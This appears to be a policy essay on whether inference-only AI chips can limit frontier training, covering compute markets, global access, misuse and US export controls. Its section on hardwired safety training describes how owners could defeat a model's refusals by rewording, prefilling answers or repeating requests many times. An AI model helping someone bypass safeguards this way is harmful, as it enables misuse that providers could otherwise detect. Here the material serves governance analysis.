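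By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold the equivalent of over 13 million H100s, while OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million. Most AI chips therefore belong to or serve organizations other than the leading laboratories, and many of these chips run recommendation systems or smaller models. If inference-only chips took over that work, the GPUs would become available to the highest bidder. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power grew faster than the world's total in 2025, so both companies would be likely bidders.

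Who gets the freed GPUs matters to someone who mainly wants to limit the number of frontier developers. If the leading laboratories keep them, progress speeds up but the number of developers stays the same. If cloud companies rent them out cheaply, a newcomer could assemble a training cluster it couldn't previously afford, and the strategy would have added a frontier developer.

### Shared factories, memory and power

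Inference-only chips displace the most GPUs when both need the same scarce parts. Yuan and Long report that high-bandwidth memory and the CoWoS packaging that joins it to processors are sold out into 2026–27. While the shortage lasts, every inference chip that uses this memory leaves less for other chips. Google's TPU 8i inference chip has 288 GB of it and its TPU 8t training chip has 216 GB, so 75 of the inference chips use as much as 100 of the training chips. If memory limits production, making more 8i chips would reduce training capacity, except for whatever training the 8i can do itself.

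Chips that avoid the scarce parts have the opposite effect. Yuan and Long promote one of these, the Skymizer HTX-301, which uses ordinary memory and a 28-nanometre process. They calculate that a $28,000 server built from these chips could run the large model DeepSeek-R1 for two users at a time, whereas the smallest GPU system that can hold the model has eight GPUs and costs about $350,000. If a hospital buys the server instead while GPUs are in short supply, NVIDIA will sell those eight GPUs to someone else, possibly for training. The chips that companies could most easily make in large numbers are therefore the ones most likely to make premise 4 false.

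Ordinary memory is also limited. Yuan and Long mention that Apple stopped offering its largest-memory desktop computers during a shortage in 2026. The same few companies make both ordinary and high-bandwidth memory and can shift some production between the two, so a very large order for DDR5-based inference chips might still displace some GPUs.

Over several years, manufacturers can build more factories. A factory for 2-nanometre chips costs about $28 billion, according to an IBS estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. A manufacturer will spend that only if it expects years of orders. Orders for inference-only chips would help to justify the investment, and the factory could also make GPUs. So an inference-only chip that displaces one GPU in 2027 might help to fund the capacity to make several more GPUs in 2030.

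Electricity can also limit training capacity. Suppose a data centre has 100 MW and uses 60 MW for serving users and 40 MW for training. If inference-only chips did all the serving with half the power, they would free 30 MW, and the operator could run 70 MW of training chips. Training capacity would rise even though the operator had removed every GPU that used to serve users. The energy savings that make specialised chips attractive therefore weaken premise 4 wherever power is scarcer than chips.

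A government could deal with displacement by paying for inference-only chips on the condition that the buyer destroys an equivalent number of GPUs, much as some countries have paid drivers to scrap old cars. In the example with 100 units, this would keep training capacity at 40. It would also be expensive, since the buyer would want compensation for hardware with years of use left. Asking buyers to cancel their GPU orders instead would be cheaper but would achieve little during a shortage, because another customer would buy those GPUs.

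### Revenue from cheaper inference

Laboratories could also use their savings on inference to pay for more training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If a third of that spending went on serving customers, the most that Downing's account allows, serving them cost about $3 billion, or 18% of revenue. Halving this cost would save Anthropic $1.5 billion in six months. Spending the whole saving on research computing would increase that budget by about a quarter, from $6 billion to $7.5 billion.

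Competition would probably force Anthropic to pass on some of the saving through lower prices. If it cut the price of $100 worth of use by the full $9 it saved, it would still have $82 left after the cost of serving, so it would gain only if customers used its models more. If they used 20 per cent more, it would have $98. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimates price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Total revenue still grew by 47 per cent.

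Revenue has not been the main limit on training. OpenAI reportedly took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and had costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so investors paid for much of its development. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It has had more trouble finding enough computing power. In the third quarter it used $5 billion worth of short-term capacity at higher prices, which was the main reason the ratio of its revenue to its computing costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72. When supply is this tight, extra revenue mostly helps one laboratory outbid another. It adds to the world's training capacity later, if higher prices lead manufacturers to expand.

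Cheaper inference could take revenue away from the frontier laboratories. They guard their models' weights closely and would be reluctant to let anyone build them into chips for general sale, so the first customers for hardwired chips will probably run open-weight models. A bank that can run an open-weight model cheaply may stop paying Anthropic or OpenAI for simpler tasks. Some companies have already started to switch to open-weight models. Sacra reports that Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built one of its models on open weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

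## Who gains access, and what risks come with it

Premise 5 is that wider access to finished models does more good than harm. "Access" can mean using a model through a provider, running one on hardware the user controls, or building one, and inference-only chips affect each differently.

| Kind of access | What it takes | Who can monitor or stop the user | What inference-only chips change |
|---|---|---|---|
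| Using a model through a provider | An account and an internet connection | The provider | Lower prices, if competition passes on the savings |
| Running a model on one's own hardware | A copy of the weights and enough chips | Usually nobody | Cheaper hardware |
| Building a model | Data, expertise and training chips | Whoever controls the training chips | Little directly, though they can generate rollouts |

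A company that relies on a provider can lose access to a model overnight if the provider closes the company's account or retires the model. If the company has the weights and the chips, it can run the model for years without anyone else seeing its prompts.

### How computing capacity is spread between countries

In October 2023, six large American and Chinese cloud companies rented out GPUs in 30 countries. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) sorts these countries by the best GPU the companies offered there. The "Compute North" had A100s or H100s, the best GPUs for training at the time. The "Compute South" had nothing better than the V100, a 2017 GPU that the paper considers adequate for running models but too slow for training them. The rest of the world, including all the poorest countries, was a "Compute Desert" with no AI chips from these companies.

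ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a 2025 update from the University of Oxford, which added three European companies:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions (clusters of data centres) | 187 | 225 |
| Cloud regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with training-grade chips | 17 | 24 |
| Countries with only inference-grade chips | 13 | 9 |

The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but the gap has not closed everywhere. Four South American countries had AI chips in the 2023 census, but only Brazil did in the update, perhaps because cloud companies retired old V100s without replacing them.

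Both censuses record which chips a country has but not how many, and the quantities are much more unequal. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

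The Compute South's V100s were NVIDIA's best training GPUs in their day, so it doesn't show what a world of inference-only chips would be like. The OECD, which now tracks chips by country, lists the V100 as suitable for fine-tuning. It lists Amazon's Inferentia2 as capable only of inference, although Rand trained an image model on it more cheaply than on Amazon's training chip. A government that used this list to exempt inference-only chips from controls would exempt Inferentia2, which is good at small training jobs.

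A country can use AI without having any chips of its own. The World Bank, in its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, describes computing power as highly tradable and estimates that the United States provides 87 per cent of the world's cloud computing exports. Cloud experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers can usually send training jobs abroad with little loss of performance, while services such as voice assistants work better on nearby machines, which is a reason to want inference chips in more countries. Low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's capacity in shared data centres. But the World Bank also lists unreliable energy, poor networks, weak local demand and a lack of expertise as obstacles, so a cheap, low-power chip would solve only part of the problem.

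### Why inference is getting cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that it fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives roughly the same rate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, but it compared prices per token, and newer models often use many more tokens to answer a question.

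Chips account for little of this fall in price. Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell for little more than they cost to run because any company can serve them. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms brought a threefold improvement each year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware improving 1.3-fold a year would account for 11 to 16 per cent of the total fall, algorithms for about half to two-thirds, and competition for the rest.

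Two examples show how algorithms can have such a large effect. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, which *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* describes as an 18-fold saving in computation without any new hardware. Newer models also use fewer tokens to reason. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million eight months later.

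Specialised chips could have a larger effect than the average GPU upgrade. If one made inference ten times cheaper, it would cut costs at once by as much as the overall trend does in 12 to 17 months. Much of the good and harm from cheap inference would therefore happen even without such a chip, about a year later.

Cheap models mostly offer what the best models could do a year or two ago. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Inference-only chips could help more people afford those frontier models, but only if the laboratories used the chips themselves or gave customers the weights.

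### Serving a large model on second-hand GPUs

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how far old hardware can provide cheap access. They built a cluster from 128 used V100s and used processors, memory and network cards, and ran it for a year. V100s cost $10,000 each in 2018 and about $60 by March 2026. The cluster would now cost $22,000, compared with $600,000 for a system with eight of NVIDIA's B200s.

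A 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit in a V100's 16 GB of memory. Cao and colleagues wrote software that gives each GPU roughly one layer of the model and passes the results along a chain of up to 80 GPUs. Each GPU sends only small messages to the next, so the V100's slower links are good enough. The cluster generated about 2,500 tokens a second in total with Llama 3.1 70B, a tenth of the B200 system's output. The table gives their estimated cost per million tokens over three years, including electricity, for short prompts and long answers.

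| System | With Chinese electricity prices | With American electricity prices |
|---|---|---|
| 8 new B200s | $0.26 | $0.26 |
| 8 used H100s | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| 8 used A100s | $0.10 | $0.11 |
| 128 used V100s | $0.07 | $0.15 |

These figures understate the relative cost of the old chips, because they include the whole B200 system but only the GPUs in the others. Counting the full $22,000 for the V100 cluster raises its cost to about $0.13 in China and $0.21 in the United States. The electricity costs also imply that each V100 draws only about 70 watts, although it can draw up to 300. If the real draw were above 100 watts, the B200s would be cheaper at American prices. The case for used A100s is stronger, because adding $30,000 for a server would raise their cost to only about $0.17.

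A skilled group that wants cheap private access to a model of this size therefore doesn't need new chips. The hardware was also acceptably reliable, with eight components needing replacement in the year. But old chips can't meet worldwide demand. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute, estimates that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, all the chips in use four years earlier would add less than 1 per cent to today's capacity. Cao and colleagues also expect used GPUs to become more expensive if many people buy them for this purpose.

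Used GPUs are flexible accelerators, but a small cluster of them poses little risk of frontier proliferation. Training LLaMA 3-70B on 128 V100s would take 31 years at 40 per cent of their peak speed, and the links between the chips would probably keep them from reaching even that speed.

### What people gain from running models themselves

Local hardware protects privacy in a way that a local branch of a foreign cloud company can't. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that a 2018 American law lets police obtain warrants for data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. A health ministry that runs a model on its own chips doesn't have to send patients' records to such a company.

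Owning inference-only chips also gives users more control. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell "sovereign" AI packages, which give governments more say over where their data goes and where models run. A Stanford HAI survey found that these packages often change the form of a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Inference-only chips would do the same, since the buyer would no longer need a provider's permission to use a model but would still need someone to make the next one.

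Narrow accelerators could benefit science without running language models. Anton has already benefited molecular simulation, and similar chips might help weather forecasting. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information and its Impact* (2026) notes that AI weather models cost far less to run than to train, but only 32 countries have the large AI data centres needed to run them reliably in the cloud. A cheap chip built for one forecasting model could let a national weather service run that model locally.

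However, these models are most accurate where there is the most training data, which is mainly in rich countries. A weather service in a region with few measurements might need to retrain the model on local data, which an inference-only chip couldn't do.

### Misuse without a provider

Running an open-weight model privately can protect a patient's information, but it can also hide criminal use. A provider that hosts a model can screen requests, close accounts and correct the model when it finds a problem. It can't do any of this with a privately run copy, and removing an open-weight model's safety training can cost only a few dollars.

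The danger added by cheaper chips depends on the kind of misuse. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only a few thousand tokens, so the price hardly matters. A fraudster who generates a million personalised messages of 1,000 tokens each needs a billion tokens, which cost $880 at the $0.88 per million tokens that Cao and colleagues report for a commercial 70-billion-parameter model. Cutting the cost to $88 would make little difference, since one successful fraud could cover either amount.

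Cheap inference matters more when misuse requires many copies of a model working for a long time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers can run many copies of a model once they have trained it. Suppose a group uses thousands of copies to search software for flaws and needs 100 billion tokens to find one worth exploiting. A 90% price cut would reduce its bill from $88,000 to $8,800, which many more criminals could afford. Defenders could search the same software for the same price, but they would also have to fix the flaws and get everyone to install the patches.

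*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes distributing weights widely and monitoring their use through the hardware. A government could require this monitoring in new inference-only chips, but buyers would lose some of the privacy that made local hardware attractive, and criminals could avoid it by using older chips. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small amounts of computing power from controls, partly to protect privacy. Such an exemption could cover hardware like the V100 cluster, which can run a 70-billion-parameter model for many people at once. The cluster's peak arithmetic speed equals that of about 16 H100s, almost exactly the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

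### Safety training that owners can't remove

A chip with a fixed model, such as Taalas's HC1, could in principle stop its owner from removing the model's safety training. The chip would have to reject adapters, or accept only ones the manufacturer had signed. The model's weights would also have to be unavailable elsewhere, but the HC1 runs a Llama model whose weights are public.

Even if a model's weights were secret and permanent, the chip's owner could still manipulate it through prompts. They could reword a refused request, remove any filter from the surrounding software, or supply the start of an answer and let the model continue. They could also repeat a request many times. If a model refused a dangerous request 99.9 per cent of the time and each attempt took 1,000 tokens, the HC1's 17,000 tokens a second would allow about 1,000 attempts a minute. If the attempts were independent, about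 one a minute would succeed on average. If the model ran on a provider's servers instead, the provider would have a chance to notice the attempts and close the account.

Flaws would be much harder to fix in a model built into a chip than in an ordinary model. If someone found a prompt that reliably defeated the safety training, the provider of an ordinary model could retrain it or add a filter within days. Producing a corrected Taalas chip would take about two months, and owners would still have to replace the old ones. Owners who valued the flaw would keep their chips, and flawed chips might also become very cheap second-hand, as V100s did.

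The manufacturer could correct some flaws with signed adapters, but the chip would then depend on secret keys, as FlexHEG does. The adapters would also need enough capacity to change the model's behaviour substantially, so someone with a stolen key could use them to remove the safety training. A fixed model is therefore best suited to low-risk tasks such as translation, where its safety training matters least.

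### Dependence on those who can train

The few developers who supplied new models to owners of inference-only chips could raise prices, stop publishing weights, or train models to favour their own interests. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of controlling computing hardware.

How serious this is depends on what the buyers would otherwise have. Inference-only chips would make a country with no AI chips less dependent on foreign providers, which could no longer cut off its access to models it already had. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that countries behind the frontier may reasonably care more about adopting AI quickly than about being self-sufficient. Most of them could not afford a frontier training run. Pre-training a model like Grok 4 in 100 days would take 29,000 H100s. At the used price of $18,500 each that Cao and colleagues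 give, the chips would cost over $500 million, not including servers, networking and electricity.

A country that could otherwise afford a few thousand GPUs would lose more. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines how Brazil and Mexico could train their own models on older GPUs by accepting longer training runs. These models might handle local languages and laws better than imported models, even if they were far less capable overall than frontier models.

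Governments could preserve this option by allowing each country a limited number of GPUs. Five hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak could train a 10-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens in a week, but would take 16 years to complete a pre-training run like Grok 4's. Such a limit would allow local models and academic research without creating new frontier developers, though someone would have to check that countries didn't pool their allowances.

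### Danger from new models and from existing ones

Supporters of inference-only chips tend to think the greatest danger comes from models nobody has built yet. More capable models might escape human control or help design weapons that today's models can't. On this view, wider use of existing models is acceptable if it limits the number of people who can build more dangerous ones. Anyone can already download capable models, and no catastrophe has followed.

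The opposing view is that some existing models are too dangerous to run without supervision. Astra, which OpenAI restricted in August 2026 over its possible hacking abilities, may be one. Its weights are not public, so people can't run it on their own chips. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are a few months to a year behind the frontier. If that gap holds, anyone with enough hardware could have access to comparable abilities by late 2027. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little computing power to train. Inference-only chips wouldn't stop people from building such models, and might help people run them.

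Whether premise 5 holds therefore depends heavily on who publishes weights. Supporters have a good reply, because limiting the number of frontier developers also limits the number who could publish a dangerous model. If each developer independently had a 5 per cent chance of publishing one in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 64 per cent with 20 developers and 23 per cent with five.

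The same strategy would make each publication more harmful, because more people would have cheap chips to run the model on. In this example, limiting the number of developers cuts the risk of publication by a factor of 2.8, so the strategy reduces the expected harm only if cheap chips increase the harm from each publication by a smaller factor. Cheap chips would hardly increase the harm from misuse that takes a few thousand tokens, but they could easily increase the harm from attacks that take billions by a factor of more than 2.8.

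## Export controls that separated inference chips from training chips

No government has yet tried to spread inference-only chips while restricting chips that can train. The closest example is American policy on selling AI chips to China. From 2024 until April 2025, Chinese companies could not legally buy NVIDIA's best training chips, but they could buy unlimited numbers of H20 GPUs. The H20 matched or beat the H100 at some kinds of inference, although its arithmetic speed was about a seventh of the H100's.

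These export controls are only loosely parallel to a safety strategy based on inference-only chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, describes the aim as restricting China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". BIS also wants to keep the United States ahead in technology (BIS 2023). Plenty of inference for Chinese hospitals and banks would be welcome under a safety strategy, but a government seeking national advantage might not want it. The H20 was also a flexible accelerator with reduced arithmetic. NVIDIA tried to keep as much performance as the rules allowed, not to make the chip hard to train on. China also has its own chip industry, unlike most of the countries that might receive inference-only chips.

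The episode is therefore useful mainly as evidence of how manufacturers design chips to fall just within a government's legal limits. It provides little evidence about whether a true inference-only chip would work.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS's main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives it a score of 15,832. At 16 bits it is half as fast, but the speed is multiplied by 16 instead of 8, so the score is almost the same. A manufacturer therefore gains almost nothing by quoting the chip's speed in a different number format.

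The first rule, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks NVIDIA was offering China the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 GB per second, and it later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) cites the A800 as an example of a loophole because it could still do complex AI work and sold very well in China. The 2022 rule was in effect a limit on link speed, like those Scher and Thiergart propose, but its threshold of 600 GB per second was 60,000 times higher than a limit of 10 MB per second.

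In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition and restricted every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, buyers could have got the same computing power by using more small chips, each below the limit. Dense chips needed a licence if their TPP was 1,600 or more, and many other chips faced a lighter requirement if their TPP was at least 2,400.

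Neither measure accounts for memory bandwidth, the main limit on decode, so the rules restricted training much more than text generation. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but not on memory already mounted beside a processor.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | Licence needed since 2022 |
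| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Unrestricted until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Unrestricted until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Unrestricted until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

### The H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its score of 2,368 is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. It has 96 GB of memory, more than the H100. BIS no longer counted link speed, so NVIDIA gave the H20 the same 900 GB per second link speed as the H100.

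Somala, in *Ban the H20*, reports that with few simultaneous users the H20 has a peak output 20 per cent higher than the H100's and a 25 per cent shorter delay between tokens. This is consistent with the chips' memory bandwidth, which would allow a single user running LLaMA 3-70B at 8 bits at most 57 tokens a second on an H20 and 48 on an H100. The advantage disappears on work that needs more arithmetic. The H20 would reach its arithmetic limit for weight multiplications at about 37 simultaneous users, compared with about 300 for the H100, and would take almost four seconds to process an 8,000-token prompt, compared with 0.6 seconds for the H100.

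The H20 could still be used for training, though it was poorly suited to it. It reportedly sold for $12,000 to $13,000, perhaps half the price of an H100, so the same amount of training arithmetic cost only about three times as much on H20s. The rule limited the performance of each chip but not how many a company could buy. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that NVIDIA made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. A million H20s have the arithmetic capacity of 150,000 H100s. The largest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips of the H100's class. Nobody is known to have put a million H20s in one cluster, and most were presumably serving users.

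In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer sell.

The restriction lasted about three months. In July, after lobbying by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the US government promised to grant licences, and in August NVIDIA agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales in China. By then, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA over alleged security flaws in the H20, which NVIDIA denied. Chinese officials were also discouraging companies from buying the chip, and sales never properly recovered.

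### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory bandwidth. Eight months earlier, the US government had restricted the H20 because it could be used in supercomputers, though the H200 has nearly seven times its arithmetic capacity. The December decision gave up whatever separation of training from inference the earlier rules had achieved.

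BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second are eligible for case-by-case review. Products already on sale meet these limits, including AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an example and which has a TPP of about 20,900. Buyers have to prevent unauthorised customers from using the chips remotely, for either training or inference.

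US approvals led to few deliveries at first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences granted between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked as not yet shipped. In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

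ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, after Beijing loosened its own block on imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which didn't have the electricity to run them.

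NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, a tenth of the number approved. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned a few days earlier, then announced that NVIDIA had stopped shipping the chips (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

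### What Chinese developers did with the chips

DeepSeek carried out the best-documented training run on a chip made for the Chinese market, training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. The run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, half as many as LLaMA 3-70B. NVIDIA had cut the H800's link speed by more than half. DeepSeek's engineers made up for this with extensive programming, which included limiting how many servers each token could be sent to and reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU, about 15 per cent, for communication.

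Evidence of training on H20s is thinner. IFP argued in April 2025 that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility where it trained a large model, which would probably have broken a separate American rule on supercomputers. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported that training a 290-billion-parameter model on a mixture of lower-grade chips, which it didn't name, cost about 20 per cent less than using high-end ones. The H20 seems to have been used mainly for inference. Somala reports that orders from ByteDance and Tencent jumped after DeepSeek released its models and demand for running them rose.

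Chinese companies have also trained large models on Chinese chips. In 2025 Huawei described training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. That takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than LLaMA 3-70B required. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its next model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers there to help. It went back to NVIDIA chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference.

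That division of labour resembles what supporters of inference-only chips want, but it didn't restrict training. A company that serves its users on H20s or Ascends can keep all its H800s for training, which is how premise 4 fails.

### Whether to restrict inference chips too

Somala wanted the United States to ban the H20 because developers now use inference to build better models as well as to run them. The paper also argues that China is unusually well placed to do inference. During a rush to build language models in 2023, Chinese companies bought large numbers of GPUs and scattered them across many sites. Some supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs were disconnected machines, which are nearly useless for a large training run but can serve users well.

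Somala estimates that export controls take one or two years to have their full effect, because buyers stockpile chips beforehand. The delay is longer for inference, since a GPU one generation old might still deliver 60 to 70 per cent of the inference performance of a current one. On this view, a government that waits until inference is clearly decisive will impose controls too late.

The same facts weaken the case for a ban. If old GPUs and disconnected clusters are good at inference, China can do a lot of it without H20s. Somala also calculates that a country with a fifteenth of the hardware could run twice as much inference if its models were 30 times as efficient. The 30-fold figure comes from the difference in cost between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1. Such a gap is unlikely to last, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies can copy them.

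The opposing argument is that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software, and takes customers from Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used this argument in July 2025 to defend the return of the H20 to the Chinese market. Huang told an interviewer that giving up that market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). NVIDIA's sales also pay for its research.

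This argument assumes that China will keep buying. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 almost as soon as it was available again, then delayed the H200 for months, and James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market. It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the restrictions gave its companies a reason to put up with worse chips in the meantime. Other large countries might respond the same way if they were offered chips designed to be unable to train models.

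Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls have limited the computing power of Chinese companies, but argues that smuggling and better algorithms make chips an unreliable chokepoint. It recommends adding limits on large training runs and on who can use frontier models and at what scale. The limits on use would control inference as well as training.

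Both sides of this debate judge inference chips by what they do for the United States, which is the debate's most worrying feature for the safety strategy. A government that lets a rival have inference chips because they seem unimportant will want to restrict them once they become valuable. If the strategy relies on export controls to steer other countries toward inference-only chips, the exemption for those chips may disappear just as the countries start to benefit from it.

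### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026) presents the rule as closing a way around the controls on physical shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule.

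A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of TPP in total to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies.

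Twelve million units of TPP is the combined TPP of about 758 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, these would take eight months to train LLaMA 3-70B and over ten years to complete a pre-training run like Grok 4's. By Etched's figures for H100 servers, they could generate about two million tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, enough to serve some 40,000 people at once. So a medium-sized company can rent all the inference it needs without a licence, but nobody can train a frontier model in a reasonable time without exceeding the limit.

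Above the limit, the rule treats training and inference the same. The summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the purpose is to prevent Chinese companies from training advanced models, but the background section refers to "training or running" them. A Chinese company that wants 5,000 H100s needs a licence whether it plans to use them for a training run or to serve customers in Brazil.

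BIS does exempt one kind of work, commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts and products people see on social media and shopping sites. Companies both train and run these systems, so the exemption depends on the purpose of the work, not on whether it involves training. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could have a legitimate use for an enormous exempt cluster. Its chips would be ordinary flexible accelerators, so someone would have to check that ByteDance wasn't also using them to train a language model.

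How the rule adds up computing power may separate training from inference more than its drafters intended. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as linked if they form a network that shares resources, balances workloads and copies data as a unified whole. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. It could serve users from all ten with little loss, but to train one model across them it would have to link them, which would take it over the limit. The strength of this barrier depends largely on how BIS interprets "linked". Separate sites can generate rollouts and send them to a training cluster over an ordinary internet connection, and it is unclear whether BIS would count those sites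 as linked.

Inference-only chips would make this kind of rule easier to enforce. A data centre that rents out GPUs has to find out who its customers are and who owns them, and shell companies can hide both. If its chips couldn't train models, it could rent them to anyone without directly adding to that customer's ability to train. The customer could still benefit indirectly, by moving inference onto the rented chips to free its other chips for training, or by using them to generate rollouts for training.

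### Writing a legal definition of an inference chip

A government that wanted to exempt inference-only chips would have to define them in a way that manufacturers could design for and customs officers could apply. Reuel and colleagues list this as an open problem, because researchers don't yet know which combination of arithmetic, memory and links best shows that a chip suits training. When Pilz and colleagues compiled their list of AI supercomputers, they judged whether unfamiliar chips could support large-scale training by looking for suitable number formats, circuits for multiplying matrices and fast memory. Most good inference chips have all of these, so the condition that mainly distinguished training chips was that someone had already used them to train a notable model. A law would have to classify chips before that happened.

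A limit on arithmetic alone would restrict some chips that are bad at training. Groq's first chip scores about 6,000 TPP, above the 2023 threshold, but it would take thousands of them to hold what a 70-billion-parameter model needs for training. The H20 stayed below the threshold, though it is much easier to train on. TPP also doesn't measure whether the owner can change a model's weights, so a larger version of Taalas's hardwired chip could need a licence even though nobody could train on it.

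The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth looks more promising, since a chip built for decode has little arithmetic capacity for its bandwidth. Dividing TPP by bandwidth in gigabytes per second gives 0.6 for the H20 and 4.7 for the H100. But it also gives 4.7 for Google's TPU 8i, an inference chip that needs plenty of arithmetic because it handles prefill. The ratio also depends on which memory is counted. The January 2026 rule counts only DRAM, the kind of memory in high-bandwidth stacks. Groq's chip uses only on-chip memory, so its bandwidth under that rule would be zero.

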